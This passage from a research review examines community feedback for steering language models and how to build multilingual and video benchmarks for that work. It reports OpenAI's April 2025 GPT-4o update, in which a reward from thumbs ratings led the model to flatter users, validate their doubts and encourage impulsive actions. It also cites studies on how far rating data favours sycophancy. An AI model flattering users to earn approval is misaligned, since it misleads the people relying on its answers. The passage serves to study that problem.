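| Chat app | Not working, last updated April 26, 2025 |
| Trained models | One, last updated December 10, 2024 |
| Feedback dataset | About 1,220 rows, last updated July 9, 2025 |

The only model on the page dates from more than three months before the launch, so it can't have learned from the public's ratings. It is a version of SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, whereas the app ran Google's Gemma 3 by default. The developers may have trained other models without releasing them, but nothing on the page shows that FeeL completed even one cycle of public feedback and retraining.

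The dataset also has fewer conversations than rows, because the app saved a new copy of a conversation after every message or rating. In one batch of test data from February 2025, five conversations produced 14 rows, including several in which someone kept switching the rating of the same greeting. At that rate, 1,220 rows would come from about 440 conversations, an average of 44 for each of ten languages, and some of those would contain no rating.

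The announcement reports no measured gain. Two members of the team, Ben Burtenshaw and Leshem Choshen, also helped write the journal article *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025). The article calls open feedback central to how models improve, but it doesn't evaluate FeeL. To show a gain, the team would have needed speakers of each language to compare answers from the original and retrained models without knowing which was which.

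FeeL seems to have had trouble getting enough people to rate answers and keeping the project running. OpenAI had plenty of users but found it hard to decide how much their ratings should count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and in more technical detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

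OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models on good example answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and included newer data.

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks what the model thinks of a weak business plan, and two answers receive scores from 0 to 1:

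| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, thumbs weighted 25% | Total, 35% | Total, 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Praises the plan | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Suppose the weight starts at 25% and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by ten percentage points. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

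OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI writes that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests missed it

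Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which give the model fixed sets of questions, and A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
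| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

The experts didn't explicitly report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the positive numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward. Part of what they measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn. If flattery raises ratings, it raises both the reward during training and the score in the test. The Community Writer on X has a similar weakness, since most of its safeguards predict the ratings it is meant to earn.

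OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How ratings can reinforce themselves

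A thumbs-up records how someone felt when they read an answer. A person may be pleased to hear that their business plan is brilliant, then regret the advice six months later. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, points out that users can't change a rating after giving it. In its first account, OpenAI accepted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

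If a developer keeps retraining a model on users' ratings, each version influences the ratings that train the next, partly because users can leave. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, where 600 (community A) like agreeable answers and 400 (community B) want the model to correct them. The developer pools everyone's ratings, so the model becomes agreeable, and a quarter of B's remaining members stop using it in each round of retraining.

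| Round | Members of A | Members of B | Share who rate agreeable answers highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 3 | 600 | 225 | 73% |
| 4 | 600 | 169 | 78% |

Nobody's taste changes in this example, but approval rises from 60% to 78% because 231 dissatisfied people leave. The developer could easily take this as evidence that the model is improving and train it further in the same direction.

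Retraining can also narrow the range of answers that users rate. Once a model rarely disagrees with anyone, users see few honest answers they could reward. Similarly, respondents in the national samples could not choose a traditional answer when every candidate answer was secular. A developer could counter this by occasionally showing users two answers that differ in how much they agree with the user.

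Pooling ratings discards the information about which community each one came from. Suppose B made up only 2% of users, and 90% of its members preferred correction while 60% of everyone else preferred agreement. The pooled share for agreement would be 59%, only one percentage point lower than without B. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that no single default could suit them all, but the update gave all of them the same personality.

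ChatGPT's interface also makes it hard for groups to form a view. *Constraining Participation* finds that its buttons collect individual reactions and discourage collective feedback or discussion. Of 526 people surveyed, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 29% had written a comment. The 76% is far above the 1–3% estimate Chang and colleagues cite, perhaps because people who answer a survey about feedback are more likely to give it. People who commented mostly wrote about the model's performance, and less often about social or ethical concerns.

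The GPT-4o incident shows only the first part of this loop. Ratings of earlier models helped shape the new one, but OpenAI withdrew it within days and doesn't report training a later model on ratings of the withdrawn one. The claim that repeated retraining makes sycophancy steadily worse is therefore a reasonable prediction that neither FeeL nor OpenAI has tested.

### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

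If people nearly always preferred flattery, any model trained on their choices would learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study by researchers at Meta, checked whether they do, using three datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public on pairs of answers, usually written by different models. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among deliberately varied answers.

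A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers then counted how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, and how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
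| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Community Alignment has the most ties, which leaves less room for a preference either way. With ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of cases in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but in 52% of cases in Community Alignment, so ties alone don't explain the difference.

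Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. The breakdown by type of claim is more informative for that reason:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
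| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This is fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Its largest gap in this table, 23.4 points, is for wrong claims about morals or relationships. Its overall gap also rises from 7.8 points when little is at stake to 16.3 when a lot is. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's ratings, because members of the public judge answers to their own questions.

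How each project collected its data could explain much of the contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters usually compare different models, so some may choose an answer because it comes from a better model that also happens to be more agreeable. Community Alignment's annotators were paid to explain many of their choices, which may have made them more careful. They also saw answers that represented different values, so disagreement may have seemed less unfriendly. The study can't separate these causes. Smitha Milli co-wrote the study and helped create Community Alignment, but the gap was still smallest in that dataset when two other models did the grading.

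A weak preference can still produce a strong habit. Suppose agreement is the only difference between two answers, and the original model gives each half the time. With the DPO formula, one can calculate how often the best-fitting model would give the agreeable one:

| Share who prefer the agreeable answer | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 59%, as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena | 67% | 97% |
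| 52%, as in Community Alignment | 55% | 73% |

A low $\beta$ lets training move the model further from the original, so a 59% majority can lead to a model that agrees almost every time. Real training rarely goes to this limit, and real answers differ in many other ways. The study didn't train any models on the three datasets, so it can't show how much sycophancy each would produce. It also examined choices between answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer.

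### What OpenAI changed and later evidence

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, and to give more weight to the impressions of people who test a model by talking to it.

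In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, offer several default personalities and explore "democratic feedback" on the model's default behaviour. Multiple personalities and democratic feedback could restore some of the differences between communities that pooling ratings removes. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it had removed the reward based on thumbs ratings, reduced its weight or kept it as it was.

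Personalisation can also make models more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on questions designed to invite sycophancy. When a short profile of an invented user came directly before a question written for that user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

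This matters for community steering because describing a group in the prompt is much like supplying a profile. The study used profiles of individuals, so it doesn't show that a community's name or description would have the same effect. A developer could test this by giving a model false claims that a community tends to believe, with and without naming the community.

Replacing users with an LLM judge does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree either. In another experiment, the same researchers selected 20 values that were likely to lead judges to favour sycophantic answers, and had a model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions favoured a value and 36.9% when they favoured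 its opposite.

The gap between the two sets of instructions grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 3.0 after 1,000, so training amplified a small bias in the reward. But the model trained with neutral instructions also agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so most of the problem came from something else. For 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

Developers can also be more selective about which reactions they learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from users while it works, first uses a language model to judge whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort don't count. Only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This removes much of the ambiguity in ordinary conversation, but a sincere "that's perfect" in response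 to a flattering answer still counts as a clear verdict.

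## Building benchmarks across languages, media and time

OpenAI's live tests did little to expose GPT-4o's flattery because they counted the same kind of ratings that had trained it. A benchmark for community steering can repeat this mistake if its reference answers come from the signal that steered the model. Its designers therefore need to choose the source of those answers before they choose languages, media or dates.

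### Who decides what the right answer is

Community members are the obvious source of data for these benchmarks. In *Wikibench* (2024), editors selected and labelled data for evaluating AI on Wikipedia. The datasets captured disagreement and uncertainty as well as consensus, and editors could also influence the overall collection process.

Recording disagreement allows fairer scoring. Suppose all ten editors call one edit damaging, but only six call a second edit damaging. If the benchmark stores only the majority answer, a model that labels both edits as not damaging is marked equally wrong on each. Storing all ten answers lets researchers give the model partial credit on the second edit.

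Few communities have as many practised volunteers as Wikipedia. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The pilot divided the work between organisations and paid speakers. Five Indian civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, explained what people ask and what makes a good answer. The researchers turned this into eight topics and four criteria. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever.

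The organisations didn't always agree. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. Several also warned that they couldn't speak for users. The speakers who rated the chatbots' answers judged accuracy from general knowledge, so if most people believe that papaya leaves cure dengue, the raters may approve an answer that repeats this claim. Hamna and colleagues accept that some factual questions may need experts.

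The instructions also influenced the questions people wrote. After seeing an example about snake bites, several speakers wrote about rat bites. Coordinators from Karya, the company that recruited the speakers, had to coach people individually, which is hard to do on a large scale. The project has still grown, and Microsoft, whose Indian research laboratory is a partner, says the first full version has more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations.

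Votes are cheaper to collect, but they can favour different qualities from those in a community's stated rules. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), a separate study from *VASTU*, analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits. Readable posts did better, and so did posts with numbers and comparisons. The researchers then read the rules of five subreddits, which mostly covered civility and formatting and did not mention numbers or comparisons. A benchmark based on those rules would therefore test something different from one based on votes.

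Votes can also penalise useful posts. Posts that were heavy on questions had about 30% lower odds of a high score, even though people who need technical help have to ask questions.

Using a model to supply the answers, as Steer-Bench did with GPT-4o, is the least expensive option, but the test then depends on how accurately the model predicts the community's answers. For a test of norms, members' own judgements seem the best source. Claims of fact need to be judged by someone with the relevant knowledge, whether or not they belong to the community.

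### Translating questions or writing them locally

Most of the world's languages have no reliable benchmarks apart from machine translations, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined five well-known English tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 items across nine of those languages.

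| English | Translation | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", as a moral judgement | French *faux*, meaning factually false | It asks about truth instead of morals |
| "Shorter distance" | Danish for "shorter time" | Stopping distance becomes stopping time |
| "Feet" | Slovenian for "metres" | The calculation no longer works |

The French error is the most worrying for a test of community norms because a model could know what French speakers consider immoral and still choose the wrong option.

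Across the five tests, models were about 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate on questions with a translation error, after accounting for faults in the English original and whether the model could answer the English version. Removing the estimated effect of these errors hardly changed the models' ranking. A translated test can therefore still show which of two models does better in French, but not that a model is worse in French than in English, because the French questions may be faulty. The tests mostly cover knowledge and reasoning, so the stable ranking may not extend to questions about norms.

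GPT-5.2, the best language model tested for checking errors automatically, found 44% of the errors that the linguists had marked, under a strict rule for matching its findings to theirs. Only one linguist worked on each language, so some of the mismatch could be a difference of opinion.

Even an accurately translated test may cover things that matter little to local people. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' test scores with votes from Chatbot Arena. Scores on CMMLU, an exam-style test written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.682 with Chinese users' votes. For two Chinese translations of MMLU, a similar English test, the correlations were only 0.473 and 0.487. CMMLU also covers different material, so the language of origin may not explain the whole gap.

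Samiksha used both approaches. The speakers wrote new questions and adapted 780 from English chatbot logs. The adapted questions contained much less detail than the new ones, mainly because the originals came from the middle of conversations and made little sense alone. For the larger version, Hamna and colleagues planned to let speakers treat such questions as starting points and rewrite them freely.

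*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) translates some of its tests but warns against translating tests of local knowledge and cultural context. Most questions about a community's norms are of this kind. Existing local material may not help much either. INCLUDE, which *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) uses as a translation-free comparison, takes its questions from regional exams in 44 languages. Exams test what pupils should know, not what a forum's members approve of.

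When Hindi and Kannada speakers write their own benchmark questions, the questions differ, so scores in the two languages aren't directly comparable. Researchers can instead report how much steering improves a model's score in each language. They could also add a small set of shared questions that speakers of every language have checked.

### How consistent LLM judges are across languages

Benchmarks that use free-text answers need a way to score them. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, as judges in a study covering 25 languages. The models saw the same answers in several languages and were asked whether each was correct. The abstract reports a mean kappa of about 0.3, but the results in the main table average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

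These low values are partly a consequence of the design, in which every answer was correct. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often the verdicts in two languages agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a judge approves nearly everything, chance agreement is already very high. Working backwards from the published figures gives the raw agreement:

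| Judge and task | Answers it approved | Kappa | Raw agreement between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa but changed its verdict far less often between languages. Neither figure measures whether a judge would catch wrong answers, because the test contained none.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used 419 pairs of answers in which one was objectively better. Four judges saw each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, with the answers in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, with half credit for a tie.

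| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts that changed from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |

Much of the change may be general instability in the judges' verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 9.3% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 13.6% of Claude Haiku's. But instability alone wouldn't make all four judges less accurate in Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini produced the Chinese versions, and its translation errors could have lowered accuracy. When Yin left out 19 suspicious items, between 9.1% and 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

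When the judges compared the same answer in English and Chinese, they usually called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply prefer English. Still, a loss of three to six points in the judge's accuracy is as large as many of the gains that steering studies report.

Most languages have far less training data than Chinese. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* reports that four judges' rankings for machine translation had a mean correlation of 0.46 in well-resourced languages but 0.04, almost no agreement, in languages with little data.

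Researchers can avoid part of this problem by having the judge work in English. In *M-GATE* (2026), models translate an English text into another language and back, and judges compare the two English versions without reading the intermediate translation. The judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 for French and 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. They gave identical grades more often for French (76%) than for Dzongkha (68%), so the higher alpha for Dzongkha probably reflects a wider range of quality in its results.

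*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) checked back-translation by scoring answers in their original language and again after translation into English. The scores were close for better-resourced languages but differed somewhat for Zulu. Back-translation can also remove slang, dialect and levels of politeness, which is a risk for community steering. If a forum's members object to an answer because it sounds too formal, the English version may not show why.

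Samiksha compared native speakers' ratings of answers from three chatbots with scores from two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, which is made by an Indian company. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the speakers' scores. The judges rated nearly everything close to the maximum, while the speakers marked answers down for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language.

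Scores bunched near the maximum lower a correlation by themselves. Hamna and colleagues' analysis also doesn't show how well the speakers agreed with each other, so some of the gap could be noise in the human ratings. Still, the judges and the speakers all ranked Llama 3.1 last. The speakers ranked Qwen3 first, as did Sarvam-M when acting as a judge, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. A judge may therefore be able to identify a clearly weak system but not to choose between two close ones.

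Using several judges can reveal such disagreements, but 15 of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* relied on a single family of models. The review also cites a study of GPT-4 in nine languages, which found that the model tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with less data. An accurate record matters most in those cases for a community benchmark. The review recommends reporting who the human raters were and how well they knew the language, since a judge's agreement with raters from outside the community means little.

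### Judging pictures and video

Four projects compared vision-language models' judgments with people's. *VRIQ* (2026) covers descriptions of images, and *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) covers generated video. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tests systems that make videos by writing code, and *AVENUE* (2026) tests edits to clips with sound.

| What the judge had to decide | Project | Agreement with people |
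|---|---|---|
| Does the description correctly identify what is in the image? | *VRIQ* | 92.8% |
| Does the video follow the prompt after it changes? | *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* | 84–85% |
| Which of two videos is better? | *VibeVideoBench* | 73.3% |
| Which of two edited clips is better? | *AVENUE* | 67.0% |

The tests differ in many ways, but agreement was higher on questions with checkable answers than on questions of preference, and community norms are closer to preference.

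Agreement between judges is again a poor substitute for agreement with people. In the residual-guidance test, three judges agreed with each other on 91% to 93% of videos, several points more often than any of them agreed with the human labels, so they probably share some mistakes. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a judge and people on answers about images. But its annotators rated how appropriate the judge's scores were, and seeing a score first may have made them more likely to accept it.

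In *VibeVideoBench*, the judges gave the two videos close scores in about a third of pairs, and their agreement with people fell to 63% on those pairs. The judges also gave pairs that people had called "both bad" the same average score as other pairs, so they could rank two videos without detecting that a community would reject both. The paper concludes that judges can rank whole systems over hundreds of tasks, but that their verdicts on single videos need further checks, including when developers use them as training rewards.

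The judge's 67.0% in *AVENUE* is close to the 71.1% rate at which people agreed with each other, but a judge could score higher than that rate. Suppose 80% of members prefer the first of two clips. Two random members agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, while a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random member 80% of the time. If people always chose one of two clips, 71.1% agreement would let such a model match individuals between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across pairs of clips. The judge may therefore be further from the best possible score than the comparison with people suggests.

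Long videos create another problem, because a judge can't watch everything. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on collections of up to 100 hours but gives them only 128 frames at a time. Frames spaced evenly over 100 hours would be about 47 minutes apart. The alternative is to search for the 64 half-minute segments that best match the question and take two frames from each, which works only if the search finds the right moment.

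Leaving out the pictures isn't a good solution either. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues predicted high-scoring Reddit posts from text alone. Predictors trained on one subreddit did better on average than a predictor trained on all 100 (AUROC 0.726 versus 0.654). The largest exceptions included forums built around pictures and memes, such as r/selfie and r/PrequelMemes. They suspect that text in these forums carries only part of what people respond to.

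### When the labels go out of date

All of those Reddit posts date from May to September 2020. In that period, posts that invited broad discussion had 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Goyal and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other periods and call for the same analysis over several years.

Earlier work found 64 values in highly upvoted comments from 2016 and 72 in comments from 2022. The totals alone don't show drift, because the two lists could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Feedback signals can also disappear. The 2020 study used votes and two paid forms of approval, awards and gold. Reddit removed both paid forms in 2023 and later brought back only awards.

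The researchers counted a post as highly upvoted if it was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. This is sensible for a benchmark of dated posts, because a forum that doubles in size will get more votes even if its members' tastes stay the same. But if members become harder to please in general, the measure will miss the change, because a quarter of posts will still count as highly upvoted.

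An old benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose it has 1,000 two-choice questions, and the community has since changed its mind on 150 of them.

| Model | Matches today's community | Score on the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follows today's norms perfectly | 100% | 85% |
| Frozen when researchers collected the labels | 85% | 100% |
| Follows today's norms on 90% of questions | 90% | 78% |

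A developer who relied on the old labels would choose the frozen model. The third row assumes that the model's mistakes are equally common on changed and unchanged questions. Its score is then

$$s = a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

where $a$ is the share of today's answers that it gets right and $d$ is the share of labels that have flipped. With $d$ at 0.15, the formula also shrinks every real difference between such models by 30%, so an improvement of five points appears as 3.5.

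To find out how much a community has changed, researchers have to ask its members again, but the answers can differ even when the community's norms haven't changed. Suppose 55% of members prefer one option and this never changes. If two separate panels of 11 members vote, their majorities will disagree 46% of the time. Researchers can estimate this noise by giving some questions to a second panel in the same month, then count only disagreement above that level as evidence of drift.

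Replacing outdated questions keeps a benchmark current but makes scores from different years hard to compare. The Indic evaluation suite addresses this by using a series of versions instead of a fixed collection. For a community benchmark, researchers would need to date each version and keep the old labels when they add new ones. They could then find that a model is right about 2026 but wrong about 2027, which is more informative than a single score.

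### How many questions a test needs

If a model gets 65% of 200 questions right, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or about 6.6 percentage points either way. Many reported gains are smaller than this.

| Questions | Margin at 65% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 6.6 points |
| 500 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 2,200 | 2.0 points |

Researchers can do better by giving both models the same questions. Suppose steering raises accuracy from 62% to 65% on 200 questions by correcting 16 answers and spoiling 10. With $b$ as the share corrected and $c$ as the share spoiled, the margin on the gain is

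$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which comes to 5.0 points. If each model had answered a different set of 200 questions, it would be 9.4. A gain of three points could still easily be chance, and researchers would need about 550 questions before the margin shrank to three points. Yin used a paired test of this kind to show that the judges' loss of accuracy in Chinese was unlikely to be luck.

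These formulas assume that every question is independent, which is rarely true for video. If 200 questions come from 20 clips, with ten questions per clip, a model that misinterprets one clip may get all ten questions about it wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions about the same clip, the 200 questions give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin at 65% rises to 11 points. Researchers gain more from adding clips than from asking more questions about each one. Extra raters make each label more reliable, but they don't make up for having too few clips.

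### A procedure for a small-language video community

Imagine a Welsh-language forum where members share and discuss farming videos. The numbers below are only an illustration, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Let members choose the material.** They pick 200 clips and write three questions about each in Welsh. Each question offers two possible replies to the clip and asks which suits the forum better. The researchers record the date, the relevant moment and whether the sound matters. They keep these clips out of any data used for steering.
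2. **Collect dated labels.** Seven members answer each question after watching the clip with sound, and the researchers store every answer. For 100 questions, a second panel answers in the same month, to measure how often the majority changes by chance.
3. **Measure how well members agree.** An eighth member answers each question without affecting its label. How often this person matches the majority of the other seven gives a practical ceiling, though a very good model could exceed it. The main work comes to 4,800 answers, or 120 each for 40 members.
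4. **Run the baselines.** The researchers test the same model without steering, with the forum's name alone and with the name of a different forum. They also test it without the video, in case the written replies give the answer away.
5. **Score facts separately.** Someone with farming or veterinary knowledge checks the factual claims in the model's own replies, without seeing which reply members preferred. The researchers never add this score to the score for fit.
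6. **Test any LLM judge in Welsh.** If members can't read every reply that the model writes, a judge can help to compare whole systems. First, though, the researchers check its verdicts against members' choices on at least 200 pairs.
7. **Repeat the work each year.** Members answer 200 of the old questions again, along with questions about new clips. As many of the original raters as possible take part, because a change of raters can look like a change in norms.

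The results might look like this after two years:

| | Fit to 2026 labels | Fit to 2027 labels | Factual claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 58% | 57% | 91% |
| Steered with 2026 feedback | 70% | 63% | 84% |
| Steered with 2027 feedback | 66% | 71% | 90% |
| The eighth member | 78% | 77% | |

With 600 questions in groups of three and the same correlation as before, the margin on each fit score is about 4.5 points. The eight-point gap between the two steered models on the 2027 labels is therefore probably real, but the four-point gap on the 2026 labels may not be. A developer who had only the 2026 labels and no check on facts would probably have kept the older model, which now suits the forum less well and makes more false claims.
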